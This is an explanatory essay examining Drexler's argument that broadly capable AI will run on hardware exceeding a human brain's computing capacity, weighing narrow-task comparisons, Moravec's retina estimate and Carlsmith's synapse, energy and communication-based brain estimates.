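# Will broadly capable AI arrive with far more computing power than a human brain?

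## The claim and what its terms mean

An AI system needs software that can do a piece of work and hardware that can run the software. Because the two improve at different rates and for different reasons, a program might reach human quality when the available machines can run it only slowly, or when they can already run it much faster than a person could do the same work. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, argued that we should expect fast machines in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report he wrote at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He concludes in Section 40 that "substantially superhuman computational capacity" will accompany software with "broad functional competencies" when such software emerges. He adds that, on the evidence he had, scenarios that assume otherwise seem unlikely.

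The conclusion matters because hardware determines how much work a given piece of software can do. If a program does research as well as a good scientist but runs at a tenth of human speed, it takes ten years to finish a project that takes the scientist one, and few laboratories would bother with it. If a million copies of the same program run at human speed, they do a million scientist-years of work every year, although they would not finish a single project a million times sooner, since most projects do not divide into a million parts. According to Drexler, limited hardware could substantially reduce the practical effect of an advance in AI software, and better-than-human hardware could greatly increase it. Abundant hardware would also leave people less time to react, since a slow and rare system would give them years to study it before it had much effect.

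### Measuring computation

The usual measure of a computer's speed is FLOP/s, the number of floating-point operations (such as additions and multiplications) it performs each second. A petaflop per second (PFLOP/s) is 10^15 FLOP/s. FLOP without the "per second" measures the total number of operations. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a model of how states compete over AI, notes that a machine running at 1 PFLOP/s for a full day performs 86,400 PFLOP.

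Drexler uses a 1 PFLOP/s machine as his reference because a laboratory could afford one by 2017. That year, the chip company Nvidia introduced a deep-learning computer that ran at 0.96 PFLOP/s and cost $150,000. At the time, a high-end graphics card for games ran at about 0.01 PFLOP/s, and the Chinese supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight ran at about 100 PFLOP/s.

Training is the computation that produces a model, and running it (engineers call this inference) is the computation that uses it. Drexler's conclusion is about running. The two can require vastly different amounts of computation. In Drexler's figures, training Google's 2016 translation system takes roughly 10^21 operations, which would occupy a 1 PFLOP/s machine for about twelve days. Running the finished system at one sentence per second takes about a ten-thousandth of the same machine's capacity. Training has grown a great deal since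 then. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, the main stage of training for a leading model now takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and lasts weeks or months.

Competence is how well and how widely a system performs tasks, while throughput is how much work it does per unit of time. Two translators who produce equally good translations, one at a page an hour and the other at a page a second, have the same competence but very different throughput.

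The natural unit of throughput for a language model is the token, the unit of text it reads or writes, which is about three quarters of an English word. A model that writes 20 tokens a second writes about 15 words a second, far faster than anyone types. But it may not work that much faster than a person, because many recent models write a long series of intermediate steps before they answer. If nine in every ten tokens go into those steps, the answer comes at only a tenth of the speed.

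FLOP/s is also an incomplete measure of a computer. The machine has to hold the model in memory and move it to the processor, and large models have to be spread over several chips that constantly exchange data. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) argues that memory and the connections between chips, rather than arithmetic, are the main limits when a language model generates text. The model produces one token at a time and cannot start on the next until it has finished the previous one, so the processor spends much of its time waiting for data. Between 2012 and 2022, the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's chips (on 64-bit numbers) rose 80-fold, while the rate at which they could move data in and out of memory rose only 17-fold.

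Operators reduce the waiting by batching, or processing many users' requests together so that each read from memory serves all of them. This raises the machine's total output but does not make any single answer arrive sooner. It is therefore easier to use spare FLOP/s to run more copies of a system than to make one copy faster.

Drexler acknowledges that floating-point performance is an imperfect measure, but replies that he only compares machines with broadly similar machines, and brains with brains. If memory limits both the system that does the task and the reference machine, much of the error should cancel out.

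### One machine and all machines

"Superhuman computational capacity" can refer to one machine or to all available machines together. Per-machine capacity is how much one affordable machine can compute compared with one human brain. Aggregate capacity is how many human workers all the hardware available to a developer, or to the world, could match in output at once.

Aggregate capacity can be superhuman when per-machine capacity is not, and it can be small even when per-machine capacity is superhuman. Suppose the first broadly capable system needs a data centre of 100,000 machines to do the work of one person. Per-machine capacity is then a hundred-thousandth of a human, and a developer with one such data centre has gained one worker. If the world has 500 of these data centres, aggregate capacity is 500 workers, which is literally superhuman but only about the staff of a large school. Now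 suppose instead that one machine does the work of ten people, but chips are so scarce that a developer can obtain only three machines. The developer's aggregate capacity is then 30 workers. Calling aggregate capacity "superhuman" is informative only with a number attached, because the word covers everything from two workers to several billion.

Drexler's own calculation is for a single machine. From comparisons on narrow tasks, he estimates that a 1 PFLOP/s computer has around ten or more times the capacity of a brain. He does not estimate how many such computers exist or discuss who could use them, although his repeated use of the word "affordable" suggests that he did not expect them to be rare.

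### What counts as broad competence

A system has broad functional competencies if it can do most kinds of cognitive task at human quality. The more familiar term is artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as a hypothetical AI that does at least as well as people on all or nearly all cognitive tasks. Many people who discuss AGI picture a single agent with its own goals, something like an artificial person. Drexler wrote his report largely to dispute that picture, and his claim about hardware does not depend on it.

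In its place he proposes comprehensive AI services. On this view, a large collection of narrower programs can be broadly competent if it has a way to send each task to the program best suited to it. In a talk, Drexler (2018) explained that "comprehensive" has the same role in this name as "general" has in AGI. Some services would be agents (a self-driving car has to plan and act), but the system would produce these agents rather than be built around them.

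Drexler models this on an ordinary organisation. A chemical company needs organic chemistry, financial management, mechanical engineering and customer relations. Nobody on its staff masters all four, and Drexler sees little benefit in merging the daily work of the four departments, since each depends only slightly on what the others know. He pictures the set of all possible tasks as a space in which similar tasks lie close together, and each service as a tile that covers part of the space. Another service can develop a program to fill a gap between tiles. The first use of the new program is slow and takes a lot of resources, because it needs data and training. A broadly competent system of this kind would therefore do some training while it works, so the line between training and running is less sharp than the definitions above suggest.

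Drexler also separates the ability to learn from the ability to perform. In the 2018 talk, he said that we call a child intelligent because it can learn and a senior expert intelligent because they can solve hard problems. People combine the two abilities, but developers can train a machine learning model and then use it without further change. "Functional" competence refers to what the system does in use.

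AI has not developed quite as Drexler pictured it in his 2019 report. He wrote that vision, translation and the game of Go each called for a separate network, but a single language model now handles a wide range of tasks. Commercial products do combine components, however. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes ChatGPT as a combination of several models of different sizes with a chat interface, web access and other software. In a later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler argues that such compound systems have become dominant. A service that nobody is using takes up storage but performs no operations, so the computation a broad system uses at a given moment depends on the parts then at work, plus whatever it takes to coordinate them.

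### Hardware overhang

Drexler expects what researchers call a hardware overhang. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, defines the term in *Hardware overhang* (2018) as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time someone develops the software. If the owners of that hardware use it to run AI, many powerful systems will probably exist as soon as one does. AI Impacts also describes the opposite case, in which the software arrives before the hardware to run it has become cheap, so the first powerful system is very expensive and similar systems remain rare for some time.

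This definition concerns aggregate capacity, since it depends on the word "many". Drexler uses the term a little differently, for any case in which advanced competence develops alongside better-than-human hardware capacity, which could be true of a single machine.

Other writers use the term differently. LessWrong's *Computing Overhang*, an entry in an online community's reference pages, emphasizes the algorithm. In its definition, a new method uses existing computers so much more efficiently than older methods that AGI needs only a small fraction of the readily available hardware. The forum post *Taboo "compute overhang"* lists several conflicting uses and advises people to avoid the term or define it each time. Its preferred definition is how quickly developers could scale up the largest training runs.

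The post also objects to the idea that an overhang exists whenever there is already enough hardware for human-level AI. The author argues that very little hardware would be enough with arbitrarily good methods, so a claim about sufficient hardware means nothing until one specifies the software. I think this is correct, and it affects how to read Drexler. His conclusion has to be about the first broadly competent software, however inefficient, and not the best software anyone could write. From here on, I use "hardware overhang" as AI Impacts defined it.

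### The argument in four premises

Drexler does not number his steps, but the argument needs four premises:

1. Machines perform narrow human tasks, such as recognising objects or transcribing speech, with a tiny part of 1 PFLOP/s.
2. The human brain spends a larger share of its own capacity on the equivalent tasks.
3. Broad competence costs no more, in proportion, than narrow competence.
4. Hardware of this kind will be plentiful when the software arrives.

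The conclusion is that broadly capable AI will have far more computing power than a human brain from the start, so it will be able to work faster than people, run as many copies, or both.

Premises 1 and 2 together let us compare a machine with a brain. Suppose, with invented figures, that a task takes a thousandth of the machine's capacity and a fiftieth of the brain's. The machine could then do the task a thousand times at once and the brain fifty times, so for this kind of work the machine has the capacity of twenty brains. The comparison requires knowing, at least roughly, how much of the brain the task would occupy, but not how neurons compute.

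Premise 3 extends the result from narrow tasks to everything else that people do with their minds. A broad system needs more computation than a speech recogniser, just as a whole brain needs more than its auditory regions. "In proportion" means that the machine's computing needs grow no faster than the brain's as the range of tasks widens. If planning, judgement and coordination require twenty times more machine computation, relative to the brain, than narrow tasks do, the twentyfold advantage in the example disappears. Drexler supports the premise with his view that broad capabilities are often built by coordinating narrower ones. In the section on hardware, he applies this view to training, where developers can train the parts separately and at the same time, but the argument depends on it applying to running the system as well.

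The fourth premise is about timing and supply. Drexler's reference machine was on sale before the software was available, so he could write of the software's "eventual" emergence into a world that already has the hardware. (The novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge had proposed an earlier version of this idea.) Running a single fast system takes only one suitable machine at a tolerable price, but running a million copies takes many machines and owners who are willing to take them off other work.

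None of the premises concerns training. Drexler accepts that training for broad tasks may be very expensive and may need much more than 1 PFLOP/s. But a developer can spread the cost over an indefinitely large number of running systems, whereas a human expert's education produces only one expert.

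## Comparing a machine with a brain through narrow tasks

The first two premises need estimates of what fraction of a 1 PFLOP/s machine a narrow task uses, and what fraction of a brain. Drexler based his on three AI systems built between 2014 and 2016, which recognised images, transcribed speech and translated text. In all three cases, he estimated that the machine had the capacity of at least 100 brains.

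### Two fractions and their ratio

Engineers usually report how many operations a system performs for each image, sentence or second of speech, so the machine's side of the comparison is fairly easy to calculate. Drexler multiplies the operations per item by the number of items a person handles each second, and calls the result the machine-task cost. He then divides it by 1 PFLOP/s to get a fraction, f_PFLOP. For images, he assumes a person handles ten a second. Carlsmith (2020), who consulted more than 30 experts on brains and computers, uses the same pace in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* Drexler estimates that recognising ten images a second requires about 10 GFLOP/s (ten billion operations a second), so f_PFLOP is one hundred-thousandth.

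The share of a brain's activity that corresponds to the machine's task is harder to find, because no brain runs an image classifier. Drexler defines immediate neural activity as all the activity in a brain at a given moment that could contribute to some task. He leaves out the formation of long-term memories because people and machines learn so differently. The task fraction, f_INA, is the activity a brain would need to do what the machine does, divided by all the activity in the brain at that time, some of which supports movement, hearing and thought. A person who looks at a photograph of a dog also notices how far away it is and whether it seems friendly. The classifier only returns a label, so f_INA should count only the activity needed for labelling.

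The capacity ratio is then:

R = f_INA / f_PFLOP

If R is 100, a 1 PFLOP/s machine has the capacity of 100 brains for this kind of work. An R of 10 means that one such machine matches ten brains, though some readers thought it meant that ten machines were needed to match one brain.

The more usual way to estimate a brain's capacity is to count its synapses (the connections between neurons) and decide how many floating-point operations a firing synapse is worth, but neuroscientists disagree on that number. Drexler does not need it, because each of his two fractions compares quantities in the same units, so the units cancel. However, this leaves nearly all the uncertainty in f_INA, which nobody can measure directly. He acknowledges this and invites readers to try their own values, based on neuroscience, introspection and personal judgement.

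### Three systems from 2014 to 2016

| Task and system | Machine-task cost | f_PFLOP | f_INA | R | Implied capacity of a brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification (Google's Inception, 2014) | 10 GFLOP/s | 10^-5 | 10^-3 | 100 | 10^13 FLOP/s |
| Speech transcription (Baidu's Deep Speech 2, 2015) | 1 GFLOP/s | 10^-6 | 10^-3 | 1,000 | 10^12 FLOP/s |
| Translation (Google's neural system, 2016) | 100 GFLOP/s | 10^-4 | 10^-2 | 100 | 10^13 FLOP/s |

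The last column is 1 PFLOP/s divided by R.

Inception sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. Visual cortex makes up more than a tenth of the brain, and Drexler supposes that the same task would need about 1% of it, or a thousandth of the brain. For speech, he puts the relevant auditory and language areas at more than 1% of the brain and supposes that transcription would need a tenth of them. For translation, he thinks people plausibly use as much as 1% of the brain's activity on vocabulary, syntax and idiom, not counting any broader understanding of the text.

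The calculation is more persuasive in reverse. Suppose a 1 PFLOP/s machine only equals a brain, so that R is 1. The brain would then have to classify images with one hundred-thousandth of its activity, the equivalent of about one million of its 100 billion neurons. It would have to transcribe speech with the equivalent of 100,000 neurons, roughly as many as a housefly has. Drexler finds such fractions implausibly small, especially since they would have to recur across many tasks. However, intuition is not a very safe guide here. A honeybee has only about a million neurons and can learn to tell pictures apart, although that is much easier than sorting photographs into 1,000 categories.

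Drexler also gives bounds for f_INA. He thinks it would be hard to argue for a value above 0.1 or below 0.001 for the parts of early vision that resemble what an image network does. As f_INA rises from 0.001 to 0.1, R rises from 100 to 10,000, and the implied capacity of a brain falls from 10^13 to 10^11 FLOP/s. The table uses the lowest value he considers defensible. His use of cortical volume is also cautious. Tissue busy with a task is more active than average (brain scanners depend on this), so its share of the brain's activity should exceed its share of the volume. The translation figure is less cautious, because "as much as 1%" sounds like a ceiling, and at 0.1% the ratio would be 10.

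*Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) describes Inception, a network designed to use about 1.5 billion multiply-adds per image. Each multiply-add is two floating-point operations, so processing ten images a second takes 30 GFLOP/s, three times Drexler's rounded figure for the machine. The team's entry in that year's ImageNet competition combined seven such networks, which together would need about 200 GFLOP/s and reduce R to 5. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues, 2015) describes a later single network that uses 5 billion multiply-adds per image, which gives an R of 10. With five guesses per image, this network missed the right label 5.6% of the time, close to the 5.1% of the best-known human annotator.

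A later network, EfficientNet-B2, reaches about the same accuracy with a billion operations per image, according to Carlsmith, or 10 GFLOP/s at ten images a second. Drexler's figure was too low for the systems of 2014 and 2015 but about right for this more efficient successor. The difference matters because his conclusion is about the first software that can do a job, and first versions are seldom the most efficient.

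### Moravec's retina

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, had made a similar comparison two decades earlier, and Drexler uses it as a cross-check. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) began with the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Scientists understood it unusually well, and robot-vision programs already did something similar. About ten times a second, the retina sends its output down about a million nerve fibres, with each fibre signalling an edge or a movement in one patch of the image.

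A robot-vision program needed about 100 computer instructions to detect one edge or movement. Matching the retina, which makes a million such detections ten times a second, would therefore take a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Moravec concluded that matching a whole brain would take 10^14 instructions per second, if the rest of the brain does as much computation for its size as the retina.

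Drexler treats an instruction as roughly equal to a floating-point operation, which gives an R of 10. He then raises it to more than 100 because he presumes that a typical piece of brain is less active than a working retina. He cites no measurement for the tenfold difference in activity that this adjustment assumes. The adjustment brings Moravec's result into line with the three cases, but the agreement would be more impressive if the unadjusted figure had matched.

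The retina estimate can also be scaled up by measures other than volume. *Robot Predictions Evolution* describes an earlier version of the calculation that used the number of neurons and gave 10^13 operations per second. Anders Sandberg, a researcher who has written on brain emulation, objected that the retina and the brain differ too much in structure to compare by volume, and preferred neuron counts. Moravec answered that the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed. Carlsmith tried mass, volume, neurons, synapses and energy use in turn. With Moravec's figure for the retina, these measures give 10^12 to 10^15 operations per second for the whole brain, or an R between 1 and 1,000. The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005) made a similar estimate from software that locates sounds and got 10^14.

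Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, processed moves at a speed equivalent to 3 × 10^12 instructions per second, about a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. The two players were closely matched, and Moravec took this as support for his estimate because he thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. But the only reason to choose one thirtieth is that it fits the estimate. An efficiency of one three-thousandth is just as plausible, and would imply a brain 100 times as powerful as he estimated.

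### Why Carlsmith gives these estimates less weight

Carlsmith calls this approach the functional method. He trusts it less than estimates built up from neurons and synapses, for three reasons. Nobody knows how much computation it would take to fully reproduce what a given part of the brain does. It is unclear what the visual cortex is doing while someone looks at a picture. And the retina may not be typical of the brain.

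The retina is probably less able to change with experience than the cortex, and it does a specialised set of jobs. Its neurons have fewer connections, and signals mostly pass through it in one direction, while the cortex has a great deal of feedback. These differences don't prove that cortex needs more computation per cubic millimetre than retina. Several of the retina specialists Carlsmith spoke to were fairly sympathetic to scaling up from retina to cortex.

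The computing power needed to reproduce the retina is a more serious problem. Besides detecting edges and movement, the retina can anticipate where a moving object will be, signal that an expected flash has failed to arrive, and adjust to a huge range of light levels. To estimate the computing power needed to reproduce more of what the retina does, Carlsmith looked at two neural networks that predict how its output cells respond to natural scenes, one by Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) and one by Batty and colleagues (2017). He estimates that modeling a whole retina this way would take 10^13 or 10^14 FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. Scaling this up to the brain gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s, which lowers R to between 0.1 and 0.00001.

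Carlsmith regards these figures as weak evidence, probably rightly. The networks were early attempts, and nobody had shown that they needed to be so large. An ordinary image classifier processes larger images, in colour, and must also detect edges, yet it runs on about 10^10 FLOP/s. The retina models also predicted the exact signals that individual cells send, while Moravec was concerned only with the information those signals carry. Still, two reasonable descriptions of what the same tissue does led to estimates of the computing power required that differ by a factor of 10,000 or more, even though the retina is one of the best-understood parts of the nervous system.

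It is hard to say which of the visual cortex's functions the classifier should count as replacing. Several experts told Carlsmith that brain areas don't each have one simple job, such as detecting edges, as neuroscientists once thought. Even in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first part of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes, a mouse's movements and its sense of where it is in a maze affect the same neurons that respond to images. Cadena and colleagues (2019) recorded 307 neurons in the V1 of monkeys and found that the image explained more than 15% of the variation in activity in only about half of them.

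Carlsmith compares the problem to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. That question may have no answer, so he doubts it is sensible to reply that the exact figure is hard to give but must be at least a millionth. If f_INA also has no true value, even Drexler's wide bounds are less reliable than they look, because there is no real quantity between them.

The comparison probably has some basis. Networks trained to recognise objects are among the best predictors of how neurons in the visual cortex respond, and some of their units detect the same oriented lines and curves as the neurons do. Carlsmith roughly estimates that such networks account for at least 7% of the variation in V1's activity. V1 contains 0.3% to 3% of the brain's neurons, so 7% of it is 0.02% to 0.2% of the brain, a range that includes Drexler's 0.1%. This match is weak support at best, because a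 network can predict part of a neuron's activity without doing the same work.

### What human level left out

By 2016 the three systems had reached or approached human scores on particular tests, and Drexler calls their abilities "human-comparable" on narrow tasks. They did considerably worse outside those tests. ImageNet classifiers had learned from pictures much like the ones in the test. When Barbu and colleagues (2019) photographed everyday objects for a new test set, ObjectNet, the performance of existing systems fell by 40 to 45%. Small changes that a person would hardly notice can also make a network mistake a school bus for an ostrich. In speech recognition, people remained better at following one voice in a crowded room.

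The tests were narrow as well. ImageNet's standard competition has 1,000 categories, while people can probably tell apart more than 10,000 kinds of object, as well as particular ones such as their own mug. A typical classifier takes in about 150,000 numbers per image, against roughly a million output fibres from each eye. The machines did have some advantages. When people saw pictures for only a fifth of a second, networks beat them by more than five percentage points on the kind of image the networks had trained on. (Few people know as many breeds of dog, either.)

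Carlsmith gives a few rough possibilities for how much more computation would close the gaps. Matching the eye's resolution might take ten times as much. A network called BiT-L, which did better on ObjectNet, though still imperfectly, needs about 100 times the computation of EfficientNet-B2. He also considers a factor of 1,000, a number he says he more or less made up. The choice of task makes a similar difference. A leading network that locates every object in a scene uses about 300 times as many operations as EfficientNet-B2, which labels the scene as a whole.

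A later estimate of the same kind shows how much the result depends on the choice of network. The forum post *estimating brain equivalent compute from image recognition* compares V1 with CoAtNet-7, a large and very accurate classifier that needs 2.6 trillion operations per image. Processing ten images a second would use 2.6% of a 1 PFLOP/s machine. V1 is about 1% of the brain by volume, so even if labelling images took all of V1, the brain would be equivalent to 2.6 PFLOP/s and R would be about 0.4. The post's author realised only after collecting most of the data that the visual cortex does far more than label still pictures, and nearly did not publish.

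Drexler could reply that he never needed the machines to match human vision. He defined f_INA as what a brain would need to do the machine's task, failures included, so he has no reason to add computation for skills the machine lacks. That is fair, but it makes his value for f_INA harder to defend. One per cent of visual cortex may be a reasonable guess for recognising objects as well as people do, but a brain that only had to match a 2014 network's poorer performance might need much less. If it needed a hundredth as much, f_INA would be 10^-5 and R would be 1. R falls whether the correction raises the machine's computing requirement or lowers the brain's share.

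### Tasks that suit the machine

The ratio also depends on how well suited the brain is to the task. Carlsmith points out that multiplying two long numbers in one's head takes a great deal of neural activity, while a computer needs only a single floating-point operation. Suppose the multiplication takes a person one minute and uses a tenth of the brain's activity. By Drexler's formula, a 1 PFLOP/s machine would then have the capacity of about six million billion brains. That figure is implausible because evolution did not shape the brain to multiply long numbers, and most of the effort goes into working around the brain's design.

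Recognising objects is a much better test, because animals that failed to spot food and predators were less likely to survive. Moravec's retina comparison is probably the best test, as both the tissue and the robot-vision programs were likely to be efficient. Speech is also a good test, since people learn it without lessons. Translation is more doubtful. People evolved to use language, but few of them need to translate a sentence every second, and those who do it for a living train for years.

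Drexler's sample is also biased toward tasks that need little computation, because he could only choose tasks that machines already did well by 2016, and engineers tend to automate the less demanding ones first. The sample therefore shows how much computation the easier parts of human ability need. It could not include planning an experiment or settling a dispute, because no machine of the time could do either with any amount of computation. Language models now do many of the missing tasks, and the computation they use to run provides a separate test.

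Finally, f_PFLOP compares the number of operations a network needs with the machine's peak speed, which Drexler defines as the rate it could reach if every arithmetic unit were always busy. Real programs run slower than that. His view that such errors cancel out would hold if he measured both numbers in the same way, for instance by timing the network on the machine. If the machine reaches only a third of its peak speed on a given network, R falls by a factor of three. Arithmetic can even take less time than fetching data. Szegedy and colleagues considered networks with most of their connections removed and concluded that, on the hardware of 2014, even a hundredfold saving in arithmetic would not be worthwhile, because the processor would spend so long looking up scattered data. This correction is small compared with the others, but like most of them it lowers R.

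### What remains of the estimate

Carlsmith combines the uncertainties in three rough scenarios for vision. All three start from EfficientNet-B2 processing ten images a second, which requires 10 GFLOP/s, the same as Drexler's Inception. The last column converts his results into Drexler's ratio.

| Scenario | Share of visual cortex used | Extra computation for human-level vision | Capacity of a brain (FLOP/s) | R |
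|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 10 times | 10^13 to 10^14 | 10 to 100 |
| Middle | 1% | 100 times | 10^15 to 10^16 | 0.1 to 1 |
| High | 0.3% | 1,000 times | 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 | 0.003 to 0.03 |

Carlsmith's middle scenario uses the same 1% of visual cortex as Drexler, but R drops from 100 to 1 or less. Most of the drop comes from the hundredfold allowance for the classifier's weaknesses. The rest arises because Carlsmith measures visual cortex by its share of the brain's neurons, which he puts at 1 to 10%, while Drexler measures it by size. They therefore disagree mainly about how good the machines were, and hardly at all about how much of the brain is at work.

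Carlsmith has very little confidence in these numbers and says that he largely made up the inputs. Still, he notes that an estimate of the brain's capacity well above 10^17 FLOP/s would imply that EfficientNet-B2 does only about a thousandth of the work of 1% of V1. He finds that hard to accept, so he counts vision as weak evidence against very high estimates. His preferred range, based on models of neurons, is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

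The narrow tasks therefore do not show that a 1 PFLOP/s machine exceeds a brain. Drexler's R of 10 or more fits the evidence if the classifiers of the 2010s did most of what the corresponding brain tissue does, and an R below 1 fits if they did only a small part of it. Still, the comparison limits how far wrong he is likely to be. At the top of Carlsmith's high scenario, matching one brain would take 300 of the 2017 machines. They would have cost $45 million, far more than Drexler meant by affordable for a laboratory, but within reach of a large technology company.

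## Other estimates of the brain's computing capacity

Comparisons with narrow tasks leave the brain's capacity uncertain by many orders of magnitude, largely because nobody knows how much of a brain an image classifier replaces. Researchers can avoid that question by counting the signals between neurons, or by working from the brain's energy supply or the rate at which it moves information. Carlsmith's preferred range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s comes from counting signals, and it gives an R between 0.01 and 100 for a 1 PFLOP/s machine.

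### Counting signals between neurons

A neuron signals by firing. An electrical pulse, called a spike, travels down its output fibre, which branches and meets other neurons at synapses. A spike that reaches a synapse makes the next neuron slightly more or less likely to fire. The simplest estimate of the computation involved multiplies three numbers:

FLOP/s = number of synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per spike at each synapse

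Carlsmith uses 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, and 1 to 100 FLOP for each spike that arrives at a synapse. Multiplying the low values gives 10^13 FLOP/s, and multiplying the high values gives 10^17 FLOP/s.

Many earlier estimates came out higher because they assumed around 100 spikes a second per neuron. Some neurons can fire that fast, but the brain doesn't have enough energy for all of them to do so. Lennie (2003) calculated how much energy a spike uses and, from that, estimated an average of 0.16 spikes a second in the cortex. At 1.8 spikes a second, the brain would use more energy than it normally does, and at 13 it would use more than the whole body. Recordings from living animals often show higher rates, possibly because electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. The experts Carlsmith consulted mostly used 1 to 10 spikes a second, so the top of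 his range could be ten times too low.

The number of operations per spike is harder to estimate. In the simplest model, a spike adds a fixed amount to the next neuron's voltage, which takes one addition. Sarpeshkar (2010) allows 40 FLOP, to track how a spike's effect changes over about 20 milliseconds. Carlsmith uses an upper value of 100 FLOP, and allows up to 100 more for learning, which changes the strength of synapses. The usual method of training artificial networks only about doubles the computation needed to run them, and several neuroscientists thought learning would add a similar proportion in the brain. But researchers do not agree on how the brain learns, and Carlsmith considers this one of his largest uncertainties.

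The formula also leaves out the computation that determines whether a neuron fires. The brain has at least 1,000 times fewer neurons than synapses, but a simulation may have to update each neuron 1,000 times a second, whereas it needs to update a synapse only when a spike arrives. The two therefore take similar amounts of computation. A simple model by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich takes 13 FLOP per neuron for each simulated millisecond, or about 10^15 FLOP/s for 100 billion neurons. The older Hodgkin-Huxley model, which follows the currents through a cell's membrane, takes about 1,200 FLOP per neuron per millisecond, or about 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith expects that many computational neuroscientists would consider the Hodgkin-Huxley model more detailed than necessary.

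A simulation could also update every synapse each millisecond, whether or not a spike had arrived. Even at one operation per update, that would take 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s. Carlsmith leaves this out of his estimate because he sees no reason to compute updates for synapses where nothing is happening. He also adds little for the brain's other signals, such as hormones that spread between cells, since most are slower or less precise than spikes. Glial cells, which support neurons and may process some information themselves, are about as numerous as neurons, but by one estimate each uses only about 3% as much energy as a neuron.

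The total could also be too high. Neurons are unreliable, and the brain seems to use large groups of them to represent the same thing. Wärnberg and Kumar (2017) report that about ten variables can describe the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons. A program that worked with those variables might need only a small fraction of the computation. Carlsmith says this possibility is the first thing he would have investigated with more time.

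### Energy and communication

The brain runs on about 20 watts, which limits how many signals it can send. *Energetics of the Brain and AI* (Sandberg, 2016) reports a calculation by Karlheinz Meier. If 100 billion neurons each fire once a second and each spike uses 10^-10 joules, they use 10 watts. If 10^15 synapses each receive one signal a second and each signal uses 10^-14 joules, they use another 10 watts. Together these account for all 20 watts, so the brain probably does not send many more than 10^15 signals through its synapses each second. The calculation supports the upper end of Carlsmith's count, but it does not establish how many floating-point operations each signal is equivalent to.

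Physics also sets a ceiling that does not depend on how neurons work. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 joules of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvin. Ordinary computation erases information all the time. (Anyone who adds 3 and 4 and keeps only the 7 can no longer tell which two numbers they started with.) At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, the minimum is:

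1.38 × 10^-23 × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10^-21 joules per bit

A 20-watt brain can therefore erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. Sandberg gives a limit of 1.6 × 10^22, a difference that hardly matters at this scale. His limit is higher because he uses 1.3 × 10^-21 joules as the minimum energy for erasing a bit, less than half of what the formula gives.

The brain probably operates far below the ceiling. Monteforte and Wolf (2010) studied a simple model of a neural network and found that it lost about one bit of information per neuron for each spike. At one spike a second, a brain of 100 billion such neurons would erase 10^11 bits a second. The minimum power physically required to do that is less than a billionth of a watt.

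The ceiling also applies to the bits the brain erases, not to the operations a computer would need to imitate it. Some physical processes use little energy but take a lot of arithmetic to simulate. Carlsmith accepts that the argument is not conclusive, but thinks it unlikely that matching a brain would take more computation than the ceiling allows.

The communication method estimates the brain's computing capacity from how fast it moves information. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* measures this in traversed edges per second (TEPS), the number of links a machine can follow each second as it searches a large network. It puts the brain at 1.8 × 10^13 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS. In a sample of eight supercomputers, the median ratio was 1.9 billion TEPS per trillion FLOP/s. If the same ratio held for the brain, its capacity would be between 9 × 10^15 and 3.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

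There is little reason to expect the same ratio in brains and computers. A conventional computer keeps its memory apart from its processor, while the brain stores and uses information in the same place, so the brain may move far more information for each calculation, which would make the estimate too high. AI Impacts did not investigate how similar the ratios are. Carlsmith discusses the method only briefly and did not check the figures.

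### What is enough and what is necessary

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to do any task a human brain can do. He puts the probability that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed at under 10%. Both judgements assume that suitable software exists, which he says may be very hard to write.

Carlsmith is a philosopher by training and describes his numbers as rough calculations to "be held lightly". He also warns that the experts who agreed to speak to him may have leaned toward lower figures. Evidence from simple animals is not very encouraging either. Biologists have had a map of the connections between the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* since 1986. When Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the worm across a wide range of situations, although lack of computing power did not seem to be the main obstacle.

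His figures estimate how much computation would be enough, and the true minimum may be much lower. He compares the problem to planning a bridge when only one such bridge exists. If that bridge contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 are enough for a new one, but a better design might need far fewer. Similarly, if we have counted the brain's computation correctly, that amount is enough to support human abilities, but another system with those abilities might need less.

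Simulating a machine's internal workings can take far more computing power than doing the same job. Carlsmith illustrates this by applying the signal-counting method to Nvidia's V100, a chip that performs about 10^14 FLOP/s. The V100 has 2 × 10^10 transistors and runs at about 10^9 cycles a second. Someone who did not understand the chip might count one operation per transistor per cycle and conclude that matching it takes 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times too high. In a real case, programmers simulated every transistor of the 6502, a simple processor that originally ran at about a million cycles a second. Their simulation ran at only about a thousand cycles a second, on a computer that ran at about a billion cycles a second.

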